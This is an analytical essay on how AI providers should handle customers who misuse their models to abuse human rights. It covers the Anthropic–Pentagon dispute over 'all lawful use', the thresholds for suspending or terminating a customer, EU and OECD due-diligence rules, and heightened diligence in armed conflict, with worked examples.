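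In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do for surveillance. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider.

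Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would label the company a "supply chain risk" or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats contradict each other, as the judge later pointed out, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

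Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. The label comes from laws meant to protect government systems from risky suppliers, and the law at issue in California was written to address sabotage by hostile actors.

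The label was a much bigger threat to Anthropic than losing the contract. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. That is at most about $100 million a year, or roughly 2% of what Anthropic earned in 2025, and a company can give that up on principle. But more than a hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. No ordinary customer can threaten a provider's other business in this way, so leverage over a government needs to be considered separately.

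OpenAI weakened Anthropic's position further. *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), by the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, recounts that OpenAI accepted "all lawful use" within 24 hours of the Pentagon's ultimatum. After a backlash inside and outside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI then announced revised terms that prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. These written limits are much like the ones Anthropic had refused to drop. It is uncertain whether they will hold, since OpenAI had admitted that it couldn't control how the government would use its technology.

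Providers and their employees did cooperate once the dispute reached court. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in California. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs in Washington from OpenAI and Google employees, four technology trade associations, civil liberties groups and 149 former judges. This joint action came after the Pentagon had found another supplier.

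Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws. It won the California case on 27 August. The judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. But she said the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, so the ruling could protect Anthropic from punishment without giving it more influence over how the military uses AI.

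On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop the model from doing national security work. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's own admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant under this law. The most worrying implication for other providers is that a customer with this legal power can cite a provider's safeguards as a reason to exclude it.

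Under the Washington ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can prohibit contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

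The request was still pending two days later. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic still has technology the government wants. In April 2026, weeks after the label, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. The National Security Agency reportedly began using it around the same time. A provider with a clearly better model is harder to replace than Hegseth suggested, but only while it keeps its lead.

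### The argument over "all lawful use"

The government's case is that elected officials should decide, because they answer to voters, while a company's managers answer mostly to its shareholders. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a pro-Trump think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its attorney Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

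Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had told the department to call in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. This also raises a practical worry, because it would be bad for a commander under attack to have to wait for a software company's permission.

This is a good argument against approving operations one at a time, but it is much weaker against limits both sides know before they sign. The California judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy. The phone call was part of an offer to make exceptions to the policy. A customer that dislikes a fixed limit can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon was always free to do.

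The human rights reply is that a use can be lawful and still violate people's rights. Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, give three reasons why the standard falls short:

- National law may be weaker than international human rights law. The United States has no federal privacy law, and it allows surveillance of foreigners abroad that also collects large amounts of Americans' data without a warrant.
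- A government may signal that it doesn't intend to follow its own laws, or get rid of the people who help it comply. The authors point to the dismantling of a Pentagon centre for protecting civilians.
- A provider that accepts the standard in Washington will find it harder to refuse other governments, including ones whose laws permit far worse.

The third reason seems the strongest, because it holds even for someone who fully trusts the American government. The Guiding Principles also support the reply, since they apply whatever local law requires. The legality of the customer's use therefore can't settle the matter.

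Still, the government's concern about private companies making up their own rules is reasonable. IHRB praised Anthropic's stand but criticised the company for framing its commitments around its leaders' values, and recommended a public human rights policy based on the Guiding Principles. Such a policy would probably have changed what Anthropic asked for, because the company's surveillance limit protected only Americans, and people in other countries have the same right to privacy.

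The dispute has also affected how other providers can negotiate. Seventeen former national security officials warned the Washington court that companies can't promise to develop AI safely if the Pentagon might give them the same label for any safeguard it dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

Civilian agencies have also been changing their contracts. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the US government, drafted a clause giving the government an "irrevocable" licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, mainly protects government data. Where it applies, it overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.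 Before signing a contract with these agencies, a provider should therefore find out which parts of its usage policy would still apply.

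## When should a provider end the relationship?

If a customer keeps abusing people despite everything the provider has tried, the provider has to decide whether to cut the customer off. Principle 19 gives four factors but no formula for weighing them. In IHRB's *UN Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights speaking*, the deputy high commissioner tells companies working in conflicts that there is "no one-size-fits-all solution", only a guiding framework. Two careful providers could therefore make different decisions about the same customer. But the factors rule out some decisions, and a provider can work out much of its approach before it has a customer like this.

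### How sure must the provider be?

Principle 19 sets no standard of proof. A provider can't wait for a court to convict its customer, because a conviction may take years or never happen. But if the provider acted on every accusation, rivals could get the customer cut off just by sending in complaints.

A sensible approach is to require more evidence for measures that do more damage or are harder to undo. A detailed complaint, even an anonymous one, is enough for the provider to start asking questions. Before restricting a function, the provider should have a credible account that is consistent with something it can check, such as a change in the customer's usage. Before terminating, it should have more evidence, ideally including independent sources that agree and a reply from the customer.

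Severity also matters. Let *p* be the probability that an allegation is true, *H* the harm that a measure would prevent if it is true, and *C* the harm that the measure would do to other people either way. The measure is worth taking, roughly, when

*p* × *H* > *C*

or, put differently, when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If a suspension would prevent a harm ten times as grave as the harm it would do, the provider should suspend the customer once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the allegation is true. Blocking a single function may hurt hardly anyone else, so a credible suspicion can be enough. *H* is smaller if the customer can simply carry on with another supplier.

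This explains why uncertainty alone isn't a good reason to wait, but it can't settle a case, because nobody can really measure torture and the loss of a translation service on the same scale.

The provider's response should also depend on why it is unsure. Companies in high-risk places typically lack reliable data, according to BSR's *Business in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Contexts*. If a customer could resolve the doubt by producing its records but refuses, the provider can reasonably suspend it for refusing, provided the contract requires cooperation. But if witnesses risk arrest for talking, a lack of complaints means very little. The commentary to Principle 18, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*, suggests consulting independent experts, including human rights defenders, when a company can't consult the affected people.

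### How long can it keep trying?

Since the commentary gives no number of days, a provider should choose a deadline before it starts negotiating, along with a test of improvement so that it doesn't mistake friendly meetings for progress. The OECD recommends "reasonable and clearly defined timelines" for corrective plans, with indicators for measuring improvement. The provider might give the tenant-screening firm from the earlier example 60 days to bring its rejection rate for applicants with foreign names close to the rate for everyone else.

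The provider shouldn't rely on the customer's own figures. Under Principle 20, companies should use outside feedback, including from the people affected, to track whether their response is working.

How long a provider can reasonably wait before ending the relationship depends on what happens to people in the meantime. If a shop's chatbot wrongly refuses refunds, the shop can pay the money back later, so 90 days may be fine. A family that loses a flat because of a biased score may have nowhere to live, which a later apology won't fix. For torture, no wait is acceptable. The number of people matters too, since a fairly minor harm that affects 1,000 people a week will have affected more than 4,000 after a month.

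An AI provider can change its service at any time, so it can often stop the abuse immediately and still give the customer plenty of time to reform. For example, it could block the tenant-screening firm's scoring function today and allow the firm three months to show that a new version is fair. The block would give the firm a strong reason to hurry and keep the provider's model from harming applicants in the meantime.

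### Restriction, suspension or termination

Restriction is usually the best choice if the abuse is confined to one function or one end user and the provider can check that the block works. It is a poor choice if the customer can get around it by rewording its requests.

Suspension is better when much of what the customer does involves abuse, but the provider is still investigating or thinks the customer might change. The provider should tell the customer exactly what it has to do to get the service back. When an operator has suspended an AI system, the OECD recommends extensive testing before the system goes back into use, ideally with outsiders involved, and a "high bar" if it has been shown to be capable of harm. A provider could similarly ask a suspended customer for an outside check rather than a promise. It should also set a date for reviewing the suspension, which could otherwise in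 effect become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

Termination makes sense if the customer intended the harm, lied about it or evaded earlier restrictions, or if little of its business would remain without the abuse. The provider loses whatever influence it still had, but a customer that has ignored a suspension probably wouldn't have listened anyway.

A provider that decides to stay has obligations too. If a company can't leave, the OECD recommends that it report the situation internally, keep monitoring the relationship and revisit the decision when circumstances change. The OECD adds that the company may benefit from explaining publicly why it stayed and what it is doing about the harm. This seems like good advice even for a provider that could leave, because a reason that its sales staff find convincing may look much weaker once published.

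### Can a paying customer be "crucial"?

The commentary calls a relationship "crucial" if it supplies something essential that has no reasonable alternative source. This definition suits buyers, such as a carmaker that can get a battery metal from only one source. It suits AI providers less well, because their customers mainly supply money, which other customers can also supply.

There is still a case for treating a very large customer as crucial, because the commentary says only that a relationship "could be deemed" crucial under this definition, which leaves room for other kinds. Suppose a start-up gets 60% of its revenue from one police force. Losing the contract could bankrupt it within months, which would put its staff out of work and cut off service to its other customers, perhaps including a hospital. Since a missing car part can count under Principle 19, it would be odd to exclude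 a bankruptcy.

On balance, though, revenue alone probably shouldn't count. The provider already considers how losing it would harm staff and other customers when it weighs the consequences of ending the relationship, so it would be counting that harm twice. Counting revenue would also let a provider gain extra time by becoming more dependent on an abuser, and the customers that spend the most are often those able to do the most damage.

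For the start-up, the answer mostly affects how long it can stay:

- If the police force is crucial, the start-up may stay for a while even after its efforts have failed, though not for long if the abuse is severe.
- If the police force isn't crucial, the start-up's dependence on the money gives it no extra time.

In both cases, the start-up can block the abusive use this week, keep selling the police a tool for typing up reports, and look for other customers. If the police will only pay for the whole package, the start-up's survival depends on the abuse, and even a generous reading of "crucial" won't justify keeping the contract for long.

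A customer may fit the definition of a crucial relationship if it is also a supplier. For example, a cloud company that resells a developer's model may also own the computers the developer uses to train its next one. If nobody else can supply enough computers, the relationship is crucial regardless of how much revenue the sales bring in.

### Is leaving a last resort?

A company that leaves can no longer influence anyone, which is one reason to treat leaving as a last resort, as the OECD does. IHRB's *Staying or Leaving Myanmar Part 2*, written a year after the country's military coup, warns that leaving may distance a company from future abuses without changing the situation on the ground. The situation could even get worse if companies that care less about human rights take over.

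The best argument for making exit the last step is that it forces the provider to consider first what would help the people its customer is abusing. A provider can leave simply to escape bad publicity, and those people may be no better off.

B4Ukraine's *Redefining 'Responsible Exit' in the Context of the Crime of Aggression* takes the other side, calling on companies to promptly suspend or end any activity that supports an aggressor's war effort. B4Ukraine is a coalition of civil society groups that campaigns for companies to leave Russia, and it has contacted more than 250 companies that still operate there. Many companies that stayed cited the harm that leaving would do, for example to their employees or to people who needed their products. B4Ukraine says that most of them had not done enough due diligence to support this claim, and that "responsible exit" had become an excuse for staying.

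The argument for ending the relationship is most persuasive when a state is behind the abuse. A private firm may not know that its hiring tool discriminates and may be glad to fix it, but a government that jails its critics does so on purpose. BSR also notes that companies typically have little leverage over governments. If persuasion is unlikely to work, the main effect of continuing to try is that more people are harmed in the meantime.

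Not all of B4Ukraine's case applies to AI providers. Much of it concerns companies whose ordinary business brings an aggressor state taxes and other economic support. But B4Ukraine's *The Business of Leaving* itself cites the UN human rights office's view that paying taxes alone does not make a company involved in a government's abuses. A provider that helps a bakery chain in such a country plan its deliveries has only a remote connection to the abuse. The case for leaving at once is stronger when a provider's model helps the security service decide whom to arrest, because that provider is far more closely connected to the abuse than a company that only pays taxes.

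The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The OECD accepts that severity alone can justify leaving, and a provider can consider and reject every milder measure in an afternoon. B4Ukraine wants companies to plan for the harm that a quick exit can do to workers and communities. Both could probably accept the position in the Clean Clothes Campaign's *CSO recommendations for responsible disengagement suspension and termination of business relationships* that a company may interrupt a relationship, temporarily or permanently, when it can't effectively prevent or reduce the harm.

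The remaining dispute is mostly about which choice a provider has to justify. Under the OECD's presumption that exit is a last resort, a provider has to explain why it left, while B4Ukraine's approach requires it to explain why it stayed. The OECD's presumption seems right for most private customers, whose conduct can often improve. B4Ukraine's approach is better for grave abuse directed by a state, because the provider is paid to stay and can easily persuade itself that further talks will help.

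### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) turns parts of the Guiding Principles into binding rules for large companies. Its original version required a company to end a relationship as a last resort if the company could not reasonably expect to deal with the harm. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026) explains that the EU removed this duty when it amended the directive in February 2026. ClientEarth's *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* likewise shows that the amended directive keeps only responsible suspension.

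If other measures have failed to prevent a harm, a company must now do the following:

- It must not start a new relationship with the business partner concerned, or extend an existing one, in connection with the harm.
- It must suspend the relationship for the activities concerned, if the law governing the relationship entitles it to.
- It must adopt a stronger plan for preventing the harm, if it can reasonably expect the plan to succeed.

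As long as the company can reasonably expect the plan to succeed, it can't be penalised merely for continuing to deal with the partner.

Before suspending, the company has to compare the harm that suspension would do with the harm it couldn't prevent. It doesn't have to suspend if it can reasonably expect the harm from suspension to be "manifestly more severe", but it must be ready to justify this to the regulator. So when the two harms are about equally bad, the company should suspend. Principle 19 has no rule for such cases, and providers could usefully adopt this one even where the directive doesn't apply. A company that does suspend must give reasonable notice, reduce the harm the suspension does and keep its decision under review.

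EU countries may be able to bring back the duty to terminate. The directive lists many due diligence rules that they can't depart from, but they can pass stricter rules on matters outside that list, and the paragraph on suspension isn't on it.

The more important limit for AI providers is that the directive generally doesn't cover what customers do with a product. It covers a company's suppliers and, on the sales side, only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company or on its behalf. If a police force uses a model to find and detain protesters, the directive doesn't require the provider to suspend the force's access. A cloud company that resells the model might count as a distributor, though it isn't obvious that access to a model is a "product" in this sense. Even if it did, the rule would cover the reseller's distribution work, not how its customers use the model.

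While the EU was negotiating the directive, OHCHR objected to leaving out harm that occurs when others use a company's products. It argued that companies can always take reasonable steps to reduce such risks, and that the law should not let them ignore their most severe harms. The objection is especially strong for AI, since a provider's worst human rights problems may well involve how customers use its products.

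The directive also applies only to very large companies. It covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with turnover above €1.5 billion within the EU. Some franchising and licensing businesses have separate thresholds. Google and Microsoft are big enough, but most AI start-ups aren't. According to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026), EU countries have until 26 July 2028 to write the rules into national law and will apply most of them from 26 July 2029.

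The directive may do more to make customers examine their AI providers than the reverse. A large bank that uses a model to provide its services may have to treat the model's developer as a supplier. If the developer mistreated the workers who label its training data, the bank might have to consider suspending the relationship.

### What the OECD's AI guidance adds

According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD published its guidance on AI on 19 February 2026. This was five days before the EU adopted its amendment. The guidance is voluntary, but unlike the directive, it covers harm done by the users of an AI system.

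The OECD suggests that companies consider turning away particular users or groups where the risk of misuse is significant. After a sale, a company can still put pressure on the buyer by withholding updates, customer support or servers. The OECD also advises companies to consider staying out of a country, or withdrawing from it, if its laws conflict with international standards and they can't respect human rights there. These recommendations don't define when a particular customer has gone too far.

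Companies can face complaints under the OECD's standards even though these are voluntary. B4Ukraine describes two such complaints, about the mining company Myanmar Metals and the telecoms company Telenor, which both left Myanmar. Government-backed complaints offices in Australia and Norway examined how the companies left as well as their decision to leave. An AI provider could therefore face an official complaint over a badly handled exit, even if leaving was the right decision.

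### Cut-offs for other reasons

Providers also cut off customers for not paying, to comply with sanctions, or because their own strategy has changed. These decisions may be reasonable, but they aren't applications of Principle 19, which starts from a harm to someone's human rights.

Anthropic, for example, already refused to serve certain places, including China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation controlled from such a place through its ownership, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there.

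Anthropic gave security and commercial reasons for banning China-controlled firms. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and these firms might use Claude to build tools that end up with the military. They might also use Claude's answers to train competing models, a technique called distillation. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reports that the ban could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and calls it the first public ban of its kind by a major American AI company.

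Some of these worries overlap with human rights, since a security service could use a model to monitor dissidents. But the rule doesn't depend on what a customer has done. A Singaporean firm that writes software for dentists loses access to Claude if a Chinese company owns 51% of it, however the firm behaves. In that case, the provider has no abuse to investigate and can't use its leverage to change the firm's conduct, because the conduct isn't the problem.

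A provider shouldn't count cut-offs like these as evidence that it enforces human rights standards. It should still consider whom they will hurt, because the dentists' patients are affected the same way whatever the reason.

### One agency out of forty

Suppose a client uses a provider's speech model to run a transcription service for 40 public agencies. One of them, a police department, transcribes secret recordings of political meetings and detains about five peaceful protesters a week based on what they said. A local human rights group sends the provider a detailed report, and the department's usage has tripled since the protests began. The provider had taken reasonable precautions and is only linked to the harm.

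Suppose also that each agency, including the police department, produces transcripts each week for about 500 people who need them, such as deaf people in court or crime victims giving statements. The provider has three main options.

| Response | Protesters detained using the service in the first 30 days | People who lose a transcript each week |
|---|---|---|
| Give the client 30 days to make the department stop | About 21, if it stops only at the deadline | None |
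| Disable the police department's access | None | 500 |
| Close the client's account | None | 20,000 |

Disabling the department's access is better than closing the account. Both end the service's part in the detentions, but closing the account also takes transcripts away from 19,500 people a week who have nothing to do with the detentions. The police might find another transcription service in either case.

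Imposing conditions is harder to compare with disabling access, because conditions would let people keep getting the transcripts they need from the police. Disabling access for 30 days would leave about 2,100 people without one. Many of them could manage with an officer's typed notes, but a protester jailed for a month cannot get that time back. The provider should therefore disable the department's access first, then discuss conditions for restoring it.

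This only works if the provider can tell the agencies apart. If all the recordings arrive through one account, the provider has to ask the client to cut off the police department, perhaps within 48 hours, and to prove that it has done so. A client that refuses, or that sends the police recordings under another agency's name, is helping the police deliberately. The provider would then have good grounds to suspend the whole account, and to close it if the client still won't cooperate.

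Suppose the police have detained nobody but keep the recordings longer than the law allows. This still violates privacy, but deleting the files would repair much of the damage. Giving the client 30 days to delete them is reasonable, provided the police stop adding new recordings in the meantime.

If the police are torturing the people they detain, the provider should disable the department's access immediately, without warning and on weaker evidence. If it can't separate the department from the other agencies, it should probably suspend the whole account while the client separates them. A two-day suspension would leave about 5,700 people without a transcript, a harm that is not manifestly worse than torture. The answer could change if six of the agencies were emergency call centres that used the transcripts to send ambulances, because even a short interruption might kill someone. The provider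 should then try to keep those six running and have its own engineers work on isolating the police.

The number of agencies involved also matters. If 30 of the 40 were using the service to detain protesters, most of what the client sells would be used for abuse. The provider should then end the relationship and help the other ten agencies find another transcription service before theirs stops.

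## What more is expected when a customer operates in armed conflict?

A provider whose customer operates in armed conflict has to consider how its service affects the fighting as well as people's rights. The Guiding Principles expect a company's checks to become more thorough as the risk of severe harm rises, as it does in armed conflict, but they don't set out a separate procedure for this. The procedure for heightened due diligence comes mainly from *Business, human rights and conflict-affected regions* (2020), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights.

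Ordinary due diligence can miss some of these harms, because a company can respect everyone's rights and still make a conflict worse. For example, its hiring may be fair, but if one ethnic group believes the company favours another, the resentment can lead to violence.

### When heightened due diligence applies

The Working Group describes four kinds of trigger:

- **Armed conflict and other instability.** This includes coups, disputed transfers of power, a war in a neighbouring country and deep inequality between groups.
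- **Weak or absent state structures.** Typical signs are courts that aren't independent, security forces that civilians don't control, and a lot of corruption.
- **A record of serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.** The danger is greater if nobody has dealt with past atrocities.
- **Warning signs.** Examples are stockpiles of weapons, emergency laws, hate speech, active militias, bans on communication channels and the expulsion of journalists or aid groups.

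Mass violence takes money, weapons and organisation, so there are usually warning signs. A provider that watches for them may have time to ask a ministry what it is buying before a war starts.

In June 2022, the Working Group and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) published a practical guide, introduced in UNDP's *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (2022). The guide covers armed conflict, widespread violence that falls short of it, and places where a war has ended but violence could return. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *New UN guidance on how businesses should ensure respect for human rights*, the guide treats sanctions as a useful indicator but no substitute for a company's own checks. A provider that only blocks sanctioned customers is therefore doing too little.

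*Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence*, UNDP's training guide (Miller, Cechvala and Kaye, 2025), lists 18 yes-or-no questions about a place. A single "yes" suggests that a company needs heightened due diligence there, unless its business is very limited. But one question is whether there is evidence of past or present violations of human rights law, and it is hard to think of a country where the answer is no. A provider with customers everywhere would therefore learn more from how many answers are yes, and which ones, than from whether any are.

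### Three customers in one war

Suppose a government is fighting rebels in its northern province, where most people speak a minority language. One provider has three customers involved:

- The defence ministry uses a model to translate and summarise intercepted phone calls.
- A logistics contractor uses it to plan lorry routes and drivers' shifts. It carries food for shops and ammunition for the army.
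- An aid agency uses it to answer messages from people who have fled their homes and to arrange food deliveries.

The Working Group wants a company to identify the root causes of the tension, then map the main actors and their capacity for violence, and then work out how its products and operations affect relations between the groups.

| Step | Defence ministry | Contractor | Aid agency |
|---|---|---|---|
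| Root causes | Police have arrested northerners arbitrarily for years | The army seized northern farms to build the road that the lorries use | Northerners believe the capital keeps food from them |
| Actors | Army commanders, rebels, and peaceful activists who share some of the rebels' demands | Officers who may force the contractor to carry ammunition, and rebels who attack its lorries | Displaced families, and soldiers who would like the agency's list of where they are |
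| The provider's own effect | A mistranslated call can put an innocent person in jail and push relatives towards the rebels | Better routes keep both the shops and the army supplied | If the model handles the northern language badly, northerners wait longer and suspect favouritism |

The Working Group warns companies not to mistake human rights defenders for a party to the conflict just because the two make similar demands. The ministry may well call both rebels. If an activist complains to the provider about the translations, forwarding the complaint to the ministry with the activist's name on it could get the activist arrested.

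The contractor may have been coerced. The Working Group calls local firms "captive" when they can't leave a war zone, because the owners and their families live there and armed groups can pressure them. If soldiers are forcing the contractor to carry ammunition, a warning from its AI provider is unlikely to change much. The provider should find out whether the firm has any choice before deciding how to use its leverage.

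### Which problem comes first?

Companies should normally deal with the most severe harms first. For conflicts, the Working Group proposed a different order in 2020:

1. Problems that are serious for both human rights and the conflict
2. Problems that are serious mainly because they could drive the conflict
3. Serious human rights problems that are unlikely to affect the conflict

Its reason was that conflict usually does more severe harm to more people. In the example, the wrongful arrests would come first because they harm the people in jail and help the rebels recruit.

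The rest of the order is harder to defend. Suppose the aid agency's chatbot answers southerners within an hour and northerners within a day, though everyone gets food in time. The difference does little direct harm but could feed resentment, so it would come second. Suppose also that the shifts the model plans for the contractor leave drivers so little sleep that several have died in crashes. If the deaths have no effect on the war, they would come third, below the chatbot's unequal response times.

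UNDP corrected its training guide on this point in April 2026. Miller and colleagues now explain that the categories are "not a fixed mitigation queue" and that the order depends on severity. An effect on the conflict still matters because it can make a harm more serious or spread it to more people. The provider should therefore fix the drivers' shifts before the chatbot, unless resentment over the food is close to causing violence.

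The training guide also expands the procedure to eight steps. One added step is to check a planned remedy with the people concerned, and against the conflict analysis, before using it. For example, a provider that disabled the northern language for every account in the country to stop the ministry's abuses could break the aid agency's chatbot. Companies should publicly disclose what they are doing about these risks, but carefully, because armed groups can read the disclosures and a detailed one could expose whoever reported the abuse.

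### Impartial but never neutral

The Working Group argues that companies are never neutral in a conflict, because their presence affects it even if they don't take a side. They can still try to be impartial by staying independent of both the government's and the armed groups' efforts, and by avoiding activities or statements that people could take as support for one side or an excuse for its abuses.

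Serving both sides on the same terms wouldn't make a provider neutral, because an army that intercepts 10,000 calls a day gains far more from a translation model than rebels who intercept 50. If governments have listed the rebels as terrorists, the provider probably can't sell to them at all, so a policy of serving every lawful customer means serving only the army. Cutting off the army isn't neutral either, since it helps the rebels.

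The advice on impartiality is more workable if it means that a provider should apply the same rules to both sides. A strict reading would rule out the ministry's contract from the start, because translating an army's intercepts supports that army. But the Working Group accepts that some companies develop and sell means of warfare, and it asks them to follow the Guiding Principles rather than to stop. A provider could, for example, refuse to help choose targets for anyone who repeatedly attacks civilians. The rule might disadvantage the army more than the rebels, but it would be impartial as long as the provider would enforce it against either.

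A provider can remain impartial while treating an invader differently from the country it invades. According to Hogan Lovells, the 2022 guide advises companies to avoid or reduce their connections to the aggressor's war effort when a war is unlawful under international law. A provider could follow this advice and still object when the defending army tortures prisoners.

### When humanitarian law applies to a provider

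International humanitarian law limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who aren't fighting. It covers wars and military occupations but not riots. It binds armies and armed groups, as well as businesses, managers and employees whose activities are closely linked to the conflict.

Deciding what counts as "closely linked" can be hard. According to the Working Group, direct military, logistical or financial support may count, even if it happens far from the battlefield or the company didn't mean to help either side. The ministry's translations and the contractor's ammunition routes probably meet this test, while the food deliveries and the aid agency's messages probably don't. The provider is one step further from the war than its customers, and its link is clearest if its engineers keep the ministry's system running.

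The Working Group does not consider technology companies a special case. It sees no fundamental difference in outcome between a mining company that knows a militia is using its trucks for attacks and a social media platform that lets known extremists post calls for the same attacks.

A close link to a war isn't a crime in itself, because much of what armies do is legal. In a submission to a UN committee, the law scholars Yilmaz Vastardis and Van Ho (2026) point out that soldiers may lawfully attack a home or a school if enemy troops are inside, and that a mistake made in good faith may also be lawful. A provider isn't complicit in a war crime just because its customer's army has destroyed a house.

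It becomes complicit by helping with a crime. As mentioned earlier, most international courts ask whether the help was given knowingly and had a substantial effect on the crime. Suppose the army is burning northern villages and uses the translated calls to choose which ones:

- **Knowledge.** An engineer who has only noticed a rise in the ministry's usage doesn't know about the burnings. An engineer who has read transcripts of officers planning them, and who then speeds up the translations, probably does.
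- **Substantial effect.** The model matters a great deal if the army has four interpreters for 10,000 calls a day. It matters much less if the army had already chosen the villages before it read any translations.

The engineer can be liable without wanting the villages burned. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court seems to require more, since it refers to help given "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, and a supplier can argue that its purpose was to get paid. That court can try only individuals, but some national courts can also try companies.

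The consequences can be serious. Prosecutors accused the cement maker Lafarge of keeping its factory in Syria running by paying the armed group ISIS. Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary agreed to plead guilty in the United States to conspiring to support terrorist organisations and to pay about $778 million, and French courts have since convicted defendants over the same arrangement. Because these cases were about supporting terrorists, a provider that sells to a recognised government wouldn't normally face the same charge.

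A provider that has committed no crime may still owe the victims a remedy, because criminal complicity generally requires actual knowledge and contribution under the Guiding Principles does not.

### Staying or leaving

OHCHR shares IHRB's concern that leaving may not help people on the ground (*Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts*, 2023). According to the 2022 guide, a hasty exit can do as much damage as one that comes too late.

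OHCHR's note isn't only about war. Joint ETIs' *Human rights due diligence in challenging contexts* (2024), by four European groups that work on labour rights in supply chains, summarises the three situations that it covers:

- conflict, political instability or systematic human rights abuse
- laws that match human rights standards but give people little protection in practice
- laws that are themselves inconsistent with human rights

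The last of these could include a peaceful country whose laws force the provider's customers to hand over their users' private messages.

Like the OECD, the Joint ETIs treat leaving as a last resort. Yilmaz Vastardis and Van Ho are more specific about when to leave. They think a business can stay if the parties are making a good-faith effort to obey humanitarian law, which includes investigating and punishing breaches, and if the business keeps up its heightened due diligence. The case for leaving is strong when the violations are serious, prolonged and the result of government policy, and the business is unlikely to change that policy. They make an exception for companies that supply essentials such as food and medicine, provided they take steps to keep the military from diverting their goods.

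What the provider in the example should do depends largely on whether burning villages is government policy. If the government is prosecuting the soldiers responsible, the provider might keep translating for the ministry under strict conditions, such as an independent check of how the army uses the calls. If the government ordered the burnings, the provider should end the ministry's contract and restrict the contractor to civilian deliveries. It should keep serving the aid agency in either case.

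In OHCHR's view, paying taxes alone doesn't involve a company in a government's abuses. But a footnote in OHCHR's note, which Yilmaz Vastardis and Van Ho quote, makes an exception for a company that is "a very significant tax contributor" to a government involved in gross violations. Few foreign AI providers are likely to meet that description.

### The call to disengage over the occupied Palestinian territory

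In *From Economy of Occupation to Economy of Genocide*, a July 2025 report, Francesca Albanese, the UN Special Rapporteur on the Palestinian territory, urged companies to promptly end all activities and relationships linked to human rights violations and international crimes against Palestinians, and to pay reparations. Special rapporteurs are independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council, and their reports aren't binding. Albanese named dozens of companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Two months later, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit.

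Her legal argument relies heavily on the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2024, which found that Israel's presence in the territory is unlawful and that states must not help to maintain it. She concluded that companies have a presumptive responsibility to withdraw completely from any dealings associated with that presence. This reverses the usual order under Principle 19, in which a company tries to use its leverage before it considers withdrawing.

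Israel denies that it is committing genocide and rejected the report as legally groundless and defamatory. The United States imposed sanctions on Albanese that month and called her accusations against American companies extreme and unfounded.

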